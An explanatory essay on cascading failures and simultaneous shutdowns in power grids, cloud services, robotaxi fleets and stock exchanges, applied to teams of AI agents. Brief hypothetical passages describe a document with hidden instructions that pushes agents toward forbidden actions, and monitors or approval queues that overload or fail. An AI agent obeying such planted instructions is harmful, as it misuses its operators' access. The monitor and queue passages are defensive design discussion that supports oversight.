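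Spain let its 400-kilovolt grid reach 435 kilovolts, although the normal European maximum is 420. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so there was little or no gap between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. Some plants had set their limits lower than the rules allowed, and others tripped instantly, without waiting for a brief spike to pass.

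Where relays measured voltage also mattered. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) explains that some relays measured it away from the plant's connection to the grid, where it could be high even if the grid's voltage was acceptable. Just before the Granada transformer tripped, the 400-kilovolt grid there was at 417.9 kilovolts, within the European range.

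There isn't enough evidence to blame the blackout on these settings. At least ten disconnections broke the rules, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026), but the panel could not establish why most of the early trips happened. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that the plants' owners said they had no fault recordings to hand over. Many clocks were also too poorly synchronised to establish the exact order of events.

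The panel identified several causes of the cascade rather than a single one, including the narrow voltage margin, the fixed power factor, the manual switching, weak voltage control by conventional power stations and the plants' protection settings. ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, told Euronews (2026) that it was "a perfect storm of multiple factors". The panel's mandate excluded questions of liability, which may have made this conclusion easier to agree on, but the panel's simulations also support it. According to Power Magazine, they showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and with enough reserve the strict settings would have done much less harm.

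Spain and Portugal had an automatic last defence that disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls. It worked as designed but didn't stop the collapse. Cutting demand solves the problem in the ten-unit model, but it can worsen a high-voltage cascade, because lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) also warns of this effect. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for that review, so its criticisms of the grid operator call for some caution, but this point doesn't depend on who was to blame.

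### August 2003 and the rule on relay settings

The blackout of 14 August 2003 spread in the more familiar way, through too much current and falling voltage. It left 50 million people without power in eight US states and Canada. Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., three high-voltage lines in Ohio tripped, according to a presentation hosted by the Santa Fe Institute. At least one had touched a tree while carrying less than its emergency rating. The local company's alarm software had failed, and its staff did not recognise the emergency.

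Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. At 4:05:57 p.m. a relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line, although it had no short circuit. Shepard (2003), in *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*, says this loss set off the wider cascade, because it closed a main path into northern Ohio. By 4:13, most of the north-east had lost power.

The relay had responded to a heavy load as if it were a short circuit. Relays of this type trip when the impedance, voltage divided by current, falls below a set limit. A line might normally run at 200 kilovolts and 2,000 amperes, which gives 100 ohms. A short circuit might change that to 60 kilovolts and 6,000 amperes, or 10 ohms. A relay that also serves as backup for distant lines needs a higher limit, say 80 ohms, because a distant fault lowers the impedance less. If a disturbance then raises the current to 2,250 amperes and lowers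 the voltage to 175 kilovolts, the relay measures 78 ohms and trips. The grid loses the line when it most needs it, although the line was carrying only an eighth more current than usual.

In March 2010 the US energy regulator, FERC, approved a rule against this, NERC's *PRC-023-1*, in its *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010). Under the rule's main option, a relay must not trip at or below 150 per cent of the line's highest seasonal rating, and engineers have to check this with the voltage at 85 per cent of normal. If the line in the example is rated at 2,000 amperes, its relay has to tolerate 3,000 amperes at 170 kilovolts. Ignoring the angle between voltage and current, which real relays also measure, the relay's limit would have to be below 57 ohms.

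The extra margin gives operators time to reduce the load themselves, but it also makes the relay less able to detect distant faults. The standard therefore also requires companies to keep reliable protection for every fault. It is not simple to apply, and guidance on its main requirement was still awaiting approval in July 2026, according to *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (Ndusorouwa, 2026).

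In Ohio in 2003, the relay responded to a short circuit that did not exist. In Spain, the voltage was often high, but some plants disconnected too early or too fast. The American rule concerns heavy current, so it would not have prevented the Spanish blackout. In both cases, the owner chose a setting to protect one piece of equipment, and nobody had checked what would happen if many devices acted on such settings during the same disturbance.

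### Azure's leap-day outage

A cascade can also carry the original fault from one machine to the next. This happened to Windows Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, on 29 February 2012. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* explains that every new virtual server created a security certificate valid for a year. The software set the expiry date by adding one to the year. On leap day this gave 29 February 2013, which doesn't exist, so the certificate couldn't be created and the program creating it shut down.

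The physical machine's software waited 25 minutes for that program to make contact, then restarted the virtual server. After three failures, it treated the problem as a hardware fault. Azure's controller then took the machine out of use and moved its virtual servers to other machines. A virtual server has to create a new certificate whenever it moves, so the move reproduced the bug on the new machine. Moving could also break virtual servers that had been running normally with an older certificate.

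Azure had a second trigger for this situation. If too many of the roughly 1,000 machines in a cluster appeared faulty, the cluster's controller stopped all automatic repairs and updates there and left the problem to people. The bug appeared at 4 p.m. Pacific time on 28 February, which was midnight in universal time. In the clusters that were installing an update, the second trigger fired 75 minutes later, after three waits of 25 minutes. Staff found the bug at 6:38 p.m. By then some customers had lost single virtual servers, but most applications that used several servers were still running, with less capacity.

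The second trigger didn't identify the cause either. It was based only on how rarely a large number of machines in one cluster suffer hardware failures within an hour or so. With repairs turned off, a virtual server on a machine with a real hardware fault would have stayed down, but that was a small harm compared with losing the cluster.

The worst damage came later, when engineers in a hurry rolled seven clusters back to an older version of the management software. They installed it on every machine at once instead of in the usual stages. The package contained a networking component that did not work with the older version, and at 2:47 a.m. every virtual server in those clusters lost its network connection, including the healthy ones. The engineers had tried the package on one machine but had not checked its network. The limit on automatic repairs could not stop a change made by hand, but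 installing the package in stages would probably have confined the failure to a few machines.

### Overloads that sustain themselves

Removing the cause does not always end a cascade. In a metastable failure, a temporary disturbance causes an overload that continues after the disturbance ends. A common example is a retry storm, in which programs that get no answer resend their requests, adding to the load that delayed the answer.

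*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. A client gives up on a request after 9 seconds and tries again, up to three times. The load rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, and the queue grew to about 100. A new request then had to wait about 10 seconds, past the 9-second limit, so clients kept repeating requests and the server spent its time on ones they had already abandoned. The queue was still full ten minutes after the load returned to its normal 9.5.

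In another run, the researchers limited new requests to 8 a second after the spike, and the queue soon emptied. An operator may therefore have to reduce the load below its normal level before the system can recover. If a false trip removes several servers for a few minutes, the shortage can start a retry storm that may continue even after the trigger is reset and the servers return. EC2's backlog in the AWS outage of October 2025 grew in a similar way.

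*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains more exactly how parts that each work correctly can damage the whole. It defines a distance from the good state for every part of a system. For a server, the distance is max(0, Q − s), where Q is the number of requests in the queue and s is the number it can handle in one step. For the client program, it is the number of unanswered requests above a normal level. Neither part's actions increase its own distance, but the client's retries can increase the server's, and the server's answers to old retries don't shorten the client's list of unanswered requests.

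Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, for parts that could settle down together under normal conditions, a self-sustaining failure requires a loop like this one, in which each part can push the next out of its good state or keep it out. A designer who finds no such loop can rule the failure out, at least in the model. A loop doesn't always lead to failure, because the outcome depends on the order in which the parts act. In the retry storm, the client could wait longer after each attempt, but the researchers prefer to have the server answer new requests before retries, which ends the storm without the longer waits. They also describe an incident at a large gaming company where the same kind of loop made the number of active servers swing up and down, so flapping can be a symptom of such a loop.

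*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Huang and colleagues of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries helped sustain more than half of them, and at least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable failures. The sample comes from incidents that companies chose to describe in public, so it is weak evidence of how common such failures are overall.

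### Delays that let the nearest device act first

Grid engineers limit cascades by giving relays different delays. When a line short-circuits, its relay trips at once. A relay further away may also detect the fault, but it waits a few tenths of a second and trips only if the fault is still there. The wait has to be longer than the nearest relay and its breaker take to clear the fault, with some margin. If they take 0.08 seconds, a delay of 0.4 seconds is ample. But when the nearest relay fails, the fault lasts five times as long.

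Software timeouts need a similar order. Suppose program A asks program B for something, and B has to ask program C. If A gives up after two seconds but B waits five seconds for C, A will send its request again while B is still working on the first one. If B instead gives up on C after one second, it has time to send A a partial answer or a clear error, and A has no reason to retry.

The Iberian panel recommended that operators check the voltage limits and minimum delays of plants' relays. A delay of a second or so would keep a plant connected through a brief spike. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs the Spanish grid, had already called for a review of the voltage settings in the networks that connect plants to its own.

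But a delay helps only if something useful happens during it. Eight units that carry 106 each will still carry 106 after ten seconds unless somebody cuts the load. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds before the collapse, when only automatic voltage control could have helped. Azure's software waited 75 minutes before it alerted anyone, and for most of that time the delay only postponed the diagnosis. Microsoft later decided to report such errors much sooner.

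### Caps on removal and failing open

A cap limits how many units a system may remove automatically. Azure's second trigger was a cap, and AWS planned one for its load balancers after the 2025 outage. The right cap depends on the load. By the formula for the ten-unit model, if each unit has a limit of 95, the system can safely remove one unit at the normal load of 85 per unit and three at a load of 60. A fixed cap of three would therefore be safe on a quiet night but would allow a collapse at the busiest hour. It is better to calculate the cap from the current load.

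A load balancer can go further and fail open, which means that when most servers fail their health checks at once, it ignores the checks and sends requests to all of them. One reason is statistical. If each of ten servers is down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that six or more are down together is about one in five billion. A fault in the health check, or one that all the servers share, is far more likely.

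One objection to both methods is that they leave faulty units running. Suppose six of ten servers are broken, and each server's share of the load is 85. If the load balancer removes the six, the other four have to carry about 212 each, and they fail too. If it fails open and keeps all ten, the four healthy servers carry their usual share and 40 per cent of requests succeed, or all of them if the health check was wrong. At a normal load of 30, however, the four healthy servers would have to carry only 75 each. Removing the broken servers would then save every request, while failing open would lose 60 per cent of them.

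So leaving faulty units in place does less harm than removing them when the healthy units have too little spare capacity and the faulty ones merely fail to answer. It is the wrong choice when a faulty unit does damage, as Knight Capital's servers did. A cap that kept some of those servers running would have prolonged the loss. It is also a poor choice for power lines, because a badly overloaded line can be damaged or start a fire. Reducing demand is usually better than preventing the relay from tripping.

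### When AI agents take over one another's work

Companies that run teams of AI agents often let one agent take over when another stops. The evidence on cascades comes from power grids and servers, so applying it to these teams is an inference, but the mechanisms carry over easily.

The ten-unit model applies almost directly to AI agents. Suppose ten agents answer customers' questions, each spends $85 an hour on computing, and a trigger halts any agent that spends more than $95 an hour. If two agents stop and the others take over their customers, the remaining eight will each spend about $106 an hour, and the trigger will halt them all. The cap was meant to catch an agent stuck in a loop, but it will have halted eight that were working normally. A cap on the cost of each task would avoid this, because taking on more customers raises an agent's hourly spending but not its cost per task.

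A task can also carry the fault from one agent to the next, as the virtual servers did at Azure. A document might contain hidden instructions that lead an agent to attempt forbidden actions. After several refused attempts, a trigger would halt the agent, and the scheduling software would give the same document to the next agent. If all ten agents run on the same model, they may well react in the same way, and one document could stop the whole team. Passing on the first agent's notes might make this more likely, since the notes could repeat the hidden instructions.

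The scheduling software can guard against this by counting halts for each task as well as for each agent. If two agents have halted on the same task, the software should set it aside for a person. One document can then halt at most two agents. Some difficult but harmless tasks will also have to wait, which does little harm if few of them are urgent.

Retry storms could arise when one agent supervises others. If the supervisor gives up on a slow agent after ten minutes and assigns the job to a second one, both may be working on it, and each might make the same payment. The extra work slows the whole team and leads the supervisor to give up on more agents. The supervisor should wait longer than its agents' own time limits and confirm that the first agent has stopped before it assigns the job again.

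When a power line trips, its load shifts to other lines within moments, but much of an agent's work can wait. A report due tomorrow, for example, can stay in a queue for an hour. It often makes sense to leave a halted agent's tasks in the queue and reassign only those that are urgent or half finished, such as a payment between two banks.

This also suggests that, for agents that can delete data or spend money, it is safer to limit handovers than halts. A limit on halts, like the one operators set on how many servers a trigger may remove, could keep a dangerous agent running simply because several others had already stopped. A limit on handovers stops the cascade without overriding any trigger. Failing open is risky because it could also keep dangerous agents running. If a monitor halts six agents out of ten within a minute, it may be broken, but six copies of one model may also have made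 the same dangerous mistake, and somebody should find out which before the agents restart.

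## Simultaneous pauses: when many machines stop for the same reason

In a simultaneous pause, many machines halt because they all respond to the same event by the same rule. Each would have stopped even if the others had kept running. Several halts within a minute may therefore not be a cascade, in which one halt leads to the next. The data centres that left Virginia's power grid in July 2024 were a simultaneous pause because they were responding to the same voltage dips. The loss there in July 2026 was partly a cascade because, by PJM's account, the first disconnections set off others.

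Spare capacity can stop a cascade, but it doesn't help in a simultaneous pause if the spare units halt under the same rule.

Suppose each of 1,000 machines spends 1 per cent of its time halted. If the halts are independent, about ten machines are down at any moment, and almost never more than 25. If all the halts have a single cause, all the machines are down together for about 88 hours a year. Each machine works 99 per cent of the time in both cases, so an operator who tracks only that figure won't notice the difference.

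### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also waits for a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road. They had worked during smaller power cuts.

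Waymo (2026) later gave California's transport regulator a timeline. Some signals were out from noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

It could have done so earlier. The Voice of San Francisco reports that company representatives told a city hearing Waymo delayed because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the power company's estimates of when the lights would return were too optimistic.

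Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some because of ordinary traffic. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of the stops, and staff or tow trucks had to retrieve it after the rest.

Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day. This suggests that the driving software could handle the junctions, but it doesn't show how many requests were unnecessary, because some of those crossings may have followed an answer from a remote worker. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure".

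### How many people a human fallback needs

A rule that tells a machine to stop and ask a person is safe only if someone answers soon. The number of people needed is:

people busy = machines × requests per machine per hour × hours per request

If each vehicle in a fleet of 1,000 requests help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, the requests require 30,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep about 8 people busy. If a power cut raises the rate to 20 requests per vehicle an hour, the fleet needs about 167 people.

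Suppose the company has 20 people on duty, more than twice what it needs on a normal day. They can answer 2,400 requests an hour, so each vehicle gets an answer about every 25 minutes. But each vehicle now needs one after every three minutes of driving, so it spends about 22 of those 25 minutes standing still. At any moment, nearly 900 of the 1,000 vehicles are waiting, although each is following a cautious rule correctly.

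Waymo's real margin is hard to judge from outside. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles. If their answers also took 30 seconds, they could handle 2.8 requests per vehicle per hour. This may be ample on most days, but a power cut can make hundreds of cars request help in the same hour.

A company can call in more staff, but they take time to arrive. Waymo told the regulator that it now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should give it more warning. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. One decision then replaces hundreds of separate answers, which is much cheaper than hiring enough staff for the worst hour. But a mistake in that decision affects every car in the region.

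Answering requests in the order they arrive may not clear a jam. Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. A car that has received an answer still can't move if another is stopped in front of it. Remote workers may therefore need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if their software presents each car as a separate case.

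### How a halt moves harm to other people

A stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone, but it can endanger people by blocking the road. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on one day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

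The same event overloaded a second human fallback, Waymo's hotline for first responders. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A state law requires companies, by 1 July 2026, to connect such callers to a person within 30 seconds.

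SFMTA acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut, and most of the extra emergency calls that day had nothing to do with the cars. But its staff were too busy to record every incident, so the city's count is incomplete. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had to move one of its cars, while city records show at least four.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, because cars already on the road still had to park or return to a depot. Stopped cars also cannot wait indefinitely. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of Waymo cars stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, some of which ran out of power and needed towing.

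A halt does much less harm if it comes before the machines are in trouble. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and held up traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Before the next storms, it paused the whole service at 4 a.m. (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Riders had to travel some other way, but Waymo did not wait for cars to block the roads. If the forecast is wrong, though, the whole city loses the service unnecessarily.

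### The market opening of 24 August 2015

US exchanges automatically pause trading in single shares as well as across the whole market. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes the single-share rule in force at the time. Each share had a reference price, usually its average over the previous five minutes, with a band on either side. For large companies and heavily traded funds, the band was 5 per cent for most of the day and 10 per cent in the first 15 minutes. If the best available price reached the edge of the band and stayed there for more than 15 seconds, trading in that share paused for at least five minutes.

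The rule suits a single share whose price has jumped because of a mistaken order. But on 24 August 2015, after heavy falls in foreign markets, a large part of the market moved at once. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reports 1,278 halts that day, 1,058 of them in just 327 exchange-traded products. Most such products are funds that hold many companies' shares and trade like a share themselves.

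A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds. If the fund trades at $95 while those shares are worth $100, professional traders buy the fund and sell the shares, which closes the gap. They need a reliable price for each share and a way to sell it, and a halt in that share removes both.

That morning, late openings left more prices missing than halts did. An SEC staff summary, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces, says that by 9:35 a.m. the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 companies listed there. Other exchanges were trading those shares, but the orders on offer were more than 70 per cent below normal for the largest companies and more than 90 per cent below normal for funds. Traders therefore had more trouble telling whether a fund was cheap, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

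Missing prices can't explain everything, because the shares held by one large fund, which tracks the Nasdaq-100 index, all opened on time and the fund's price still swung violently. Gerig and Murphy found that the quarter of funds that usually moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that moved least closely with it. This fits a shared cause, since people trying to get out of the whole market quickly would sell the funds that follow it most closely. But the halts and late openings also made funds harder to price, so the day had some features of a cascade too.

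The products that halted did so about three times each on average. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*, notes that 60 per cent of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. Those halts interrupted the recovery. One reason for them, according to Financial Advisor, was that NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed many of the funds, allowed only a narrow range of prices when trading restarted. A fund that had fallen too far could recover only part of the way in one auction, and the next rise could halt it again.

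Investors who sold during those minutes bore the losses. Many had left stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a holding when its price falls to a chosen level. One financial adviser told InvestmentNews that orders set to sell after a 15 per cent fall had sold at 30 per cent down, because there were no buyers in between. His clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes of the opening. By midday, most prices were back near where they had started.

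### How the exchanges changed the rules

In July 2016 the exchanges changed how they set the first reference price of the day. If a share had no trade in its opening auction, the old rule used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell, which can be far apart at the opening. According to the SEC, the exchanges' analysis showed that this often gave a skewed price, and that most halts happened in shares with no opening trade. Many of the bands had therefore been set around skewed prices.

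In January 2017 the SEC approved a larger reform in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (Federal Register, 2017). Previously, other exchanges could start trading a share if its main exchange had not reopened it after ten minutes. Under the new rule, they must wait for the main exchange's auction, however long it takes, and nobody can trade the share without price bands in force. Companion changes, described in another Federal Register order, let an exchange widen the price limits in its reopening auction, but only in the direction of the imbalance. If there are too many buyers, for example, only the upper limit moves.

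These changes make a reset depend on finding a workable price instead of on elapsed time. According to the order, the exchanges expected this to reduce repeated halts, but that isn't evidence that it did. Because the reform makes the other exchanges depend on the main one, the rule has an exception for a technical failure there. In that case, the others can reopen after at least ten minutes, with bands three times the usual width for the first 30 seconds.

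### The Facebook outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram were unreachable for about six hours. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* describes the outage as seen from another company's network. The services' domain names stopped resolving to IP addresses, and all the data centres appeared to have been disconnected at once.

According to BTW Media's summary of Facebook's explanation, engineers doing maintenance ran a command to check the capacity of the network linking the company's data centres. The command disconnected the data centres instead, and a bug kept a checking tool from blocking it.

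Facebook's DNS servers, which supplied those addresses, were each set to stop announcing their own address to the rest of the internet if they lost contact with the data centres. This works well when one site has a broken connection, because users' requests then go to another site. On that day every site lost contact, so all the servers stopped announcing their addresses. They were still running, but nobody outside could reach them.

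The withdrawals probably made little difference to most users at first, because a working name would have led them to data centres that were already cut off. But they gave engineers another fault to fix. The engineers had also lost both their normal remote access and the separate emergency connection, as BTW Media notes, and had to make repairs on site. Small businesses that sold through Facebook lost trade because of Facebook's maintenance error.

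A server that loses contact with a data centre can't determine from that alone whether only its own link has failed or every server's has. Michael Thomas, in a message on the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2021), suggested that several servers should have to agree that something is broken before any of them withdraws. Agreement alone would not have helped here, since every server would have reported the same failure. A better rule is for a server to withdraw only if another site reports that it is still in contact. If no site is, withdrawing can't send users to a better-connected server. The servers would also need to exchange these reports without relying on the failed network.

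### Many AI agents on one model, one monitor or one approval queue

A company with 200 AI agents may run them all on one language model, score their actions with one monitor and send difficult decisions to one group of staff. This is cheap and easy to manage, but the model, the monitor and the staff can each halt all the agents at once.

An update to the model might change how it words a routine command. If the permission system no longer recognises the command, each agent is denied repeatedly, and a trigger that counts denials halts all 200. An update to the monitor could also halt them all if the monitor then scores ordinary actions slightly higher. The company can reduce both risks by giving an update to ten agents first and waiting long enough to see whether they halt more often.

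If the monitor stops working, the agents are in much the same position as Facebook's servers. A rule that halts an agent whenever the monitor doesn't respond is sensible when one agent has a bad connection, but it stops the whole company's work when the monitor is down for everyone. Letting agents carry on without a monitor is dangerous if they can spend money. One compromise is to let them keep reading and drafting during the outage, but hold payments and deletions until the monitor is back.

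The same arithmetic applies to the approval queue as to the vehicle fleet. If each of the 200 agents asks for an approval every two hours and each decision takes three minutes, the company needs five people to handle the requests. If a change in a supplier's website makes every agent ask four times an hour, the company needs 40. Waiting agents don't block ambulances as stopped cars can, so the backlog may be less visible. The backlog may also pressure staff to approve requests without reading them, and the safeguard would then appear to work when it doesn't.

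Waymo's two fixes would suit this queue. An alert on the total number of requests would show that something has changed for all the agents, which a reviewer couldn't tell from a single request. Software could also group requests about the same question, so that one person can study the changed website carefully and answer for everyone. That person should take more care than with a normal approval, because a wrong answer could authorise 200 mistakes. Urgent requests, such as one from an agent halfway through a payment, should go first.

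The company also has to consider who depends on the agents. If one agent that reorders medicines for a hospital halts, a member of staff can place its orders, but if all of them halt on the same morning, there may not be enough people who know how. If staff had a list of the day's orders that they could read without the agents, they could start with the medicines closest to running out.

### Identical or varied rules

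There are good reasons to give all units the same rules, even though varying them would be a simple way to avoid simultaneous pauses. Identical rules are predictable, an auditor can check them once, and a correction to one applies to all. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, which would be harder if the cars behaved differently from one another. The exchanges' experience in 2015 also supports common rules. *Traders, Start Your Engines*, from ICI, the trade association for investment funds, attributes part of the trouble to the exchanges' lack of a common way to reopen a halted share.

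Varying the limits at which agents halt helps because a borderline signal then stops only some of them. Suppose 200 agents halt when more than 5 per cent of requests to a shared service fail. A rise to 5.1 per cent stops all of them. If their limits are spread evenly between 4 and 6 per cent, the same rise stops about 110. But a rise to 7 per cent stops all the agents under either rule, so varied limits help least in the worst disturbances. The agents with a 4 per cent limit will also have more false trips.

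Giving agents different limits can turn a simultaneous pause into a cascade if the agents that stop first hand their work to the others. Stricter voltage limits at some Spanish power plants did not protect the grid in 2025. Different limits are therefore safer when a halted agent's work can wait.

Varying the equipment is often better than varying the limit. A company could put half its agents on a second monitor from a different developer, so that a faulty update to one monitor stops only half of them. The company would then have to audit two monitors, and one will probably miss more than the other. Different models also tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the second monitor protects better against a bad update than against a danger that both miss.

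Restart times are the easiest thing to vary. If 200 agents resume at once, they may overload the service whose failure stopped them. Each agent could instead wait a random time, up to ten minutes, after the all-clear, which would spread the restarts to about 20 a minute. An auditor can still check the restarts, because every agent follows the same written rule and the software can record each delay.

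## How expecting a trigger changes behaviour before it fires

People who know a trigger's limit and expect to lose something when it fires may act before it does, and their actions can push the signal it monitors towards the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. Most of the evidence comes from stock exchanges, where the limits are public and a halt stops people from selling.

### How a halt can bring itself closer

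Suppose an exchange closes for the day if its index falls 7 per cent, and by eleven in the morning the index is down 6 per cent. An investor who may need cash that afternoon now has a reason to sell unrelated to the companies, because nobody can sell after the halt. A few such sales increase the fall to 6.3 per cent and make a halt more likely, so investors who were content to wait at 6 per cent sell too. Buyers hold back because they might be unable to resell until the next day. The exchange may close on a day when the fall would otherwise have stopped at 6 per cent.

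A halt of 15 minutes gives people much less reason to hurry than one that lasts until the next morning.

### A model of trading before a halt

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to work out how a coming halt affects prices. An earlier draft (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) sets out the basic version, in which nobody lacks information and the market works perfectly until it closes. Two groups of investors disagree about how fast dividends will grow. One group's forecast is correct, while the other group becomes more optimistic after good news and more pessimistic after bad news. Both groups can borrow to buy more shares.

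While the market is open, the price is an average of what the two groups think a share is worth, weighted by their wealth. Suppose the optimists value a share at $100 and hold 80 per cent of the wealth, while the pessimists value it at $90, so the price is $98. The optimists have bought some of their shares with borrowed money, which is tolerable as long as they can sell when bad news arrives. If the market closes, they can't sell, and the debt could ruin them, so they have to sell shares and repay their loans before it closes. The only buyers are the pessimists, who will pay $90. The price therefore has to fall by $8, although nobody has changed their mind about what the shares are worth.

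If the pessimists held half the wealth, the price would start at $95 and fall by only $5. So the drop is larger when there are few pessimists, which Chen and colleagues found surprising.

The optimists start repaying their loans as the price nears the limit. Bad news then lowers the price both because dividends look worse and because a closure is more likely. This makes the price more volatile, especially close to the limit and early in the day, when a closure would last longest. It also raises the chance of reaching the limit within a given time.

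Prices from a period without a trigger don't reflect how traders behave when they expect one. Anyone who uses those prices to choose a limit will underestimate how often it will trip, and may set it too tight.

A tight limit does make days with very large price swings rarer in the model, because a closed market can't fall any further, but it makes medium-sized swings more common. Whether investors are better off overall depends on why they trade. Some trade to share risk, for example by selling shares to someone who can better afford a loss. A halt prevents this and leaves them worse off. Others speculate on mistaken beliefs, and a halt can protect them from their own trades. The 2017 draft included only the first motive and found only a loss, while the 2024 version includes both and finds that a halt can do either harm or good.

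Chen and colleagues tested the model on trades from 2013 to 2020 in E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts that closely follow the S&P 500 index. They measured how far the market was from the nearest limit at each moment. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, as that distance shrank, prices became more volatile, sudden moves were more often downward and trading increased. Volatility rose most steeply close to the limit.

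These results agree with the model, but they come from a market that was rarely near its limit. According to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, the index fell by 6 per cent or more on only five days in those years, all in March 2020. Markets also tend to be more volatile after a large fall even without a trigger, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern the trigger caused. Three of the four researchers work at universities, and the fourth, Petukhov, works at the investment firm Citadel. They declared no conflicts of interest.

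### When a tight limit stops a run and when it starts one

Investors may also sell early because they fear having to sell after everyone else. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) models a market with an early and a late period. In either period, investors may suddenly need cash at the same time. Every sale lowers the price, so the last to sell get the least. Some therefore sell in the early period in case they need cash in the late one, and if that need never comes, the sale was unnecessary.

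Suppose a share is worth $100 to someone who can keep it, but would fetch only $80 in a later rush for cash. If there is a 10 per cent chance of that rush, waiting costs $2 on average. Without a trigger, early selling stops once the price falls to $98, because selling for less would cost more than waiting. A trigger that halts early trading at $99 would create a run, because early sellers could then lose at most $1, which is less than the cost of waiting. Everyone would try to sell at once, and the market would halt.

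If the chance of a later rush is 50 per cent, waiting costs $10 on average, and without a trigger the early selling would continue until the price fell to $90. The halt at $99 prevents most of that selling. Bongaerts and colleagues recommend a tight limit in this case, and a loose one when investors are likely to need cash already, because a halt would only keep them from getting it.

A regulator would find this advice hard to follow, because someone who needs cash and someone who is only being cautious place the same order. The researchers show how to estimate the two probabilities from market data, but the estimates would have to be accurate, because in the example the same limit is harmful at 10 per cent and useful at 50.

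### China's four-day trial

Chinese share prices fell by 45 per cent between June and August 2015, and the securities regulator responded with a market-wide trigger. From 1 January 2016, a 5 per cent move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move would close the market for the day.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that on 4 January, the first trading day, the index was down 5 per cent at 1:12 p.m. Trading restarted 15 minutes later, and the fall reached 7 per cent in less than seven minutes. On 7 January, the index hit the first limit at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading restarted. Investors could trade for about 14 minutes that day.

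After the first closure, the regulator defended the rule, saying that the halt had helped to calm investors and that the market needed time to adapt (Science and Technology Daily, *证监会发声明 回应大股东减持、熔断机制*, 2016). Two days later, it suspended the rule, saying that the rule had a "magnet effect" and had done more harm than good, but was not the main reason for the fall in prices (SHINE, *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*).

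The regulator had an interest in saying that its rule was not the main cause, but other causes were plausible. SHINE mentions a sharp fall in the currency, weak manufacturing and services figures, and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. Jian and colleagues write that there was no major economic news in those four days, which seems to conflict with that list.

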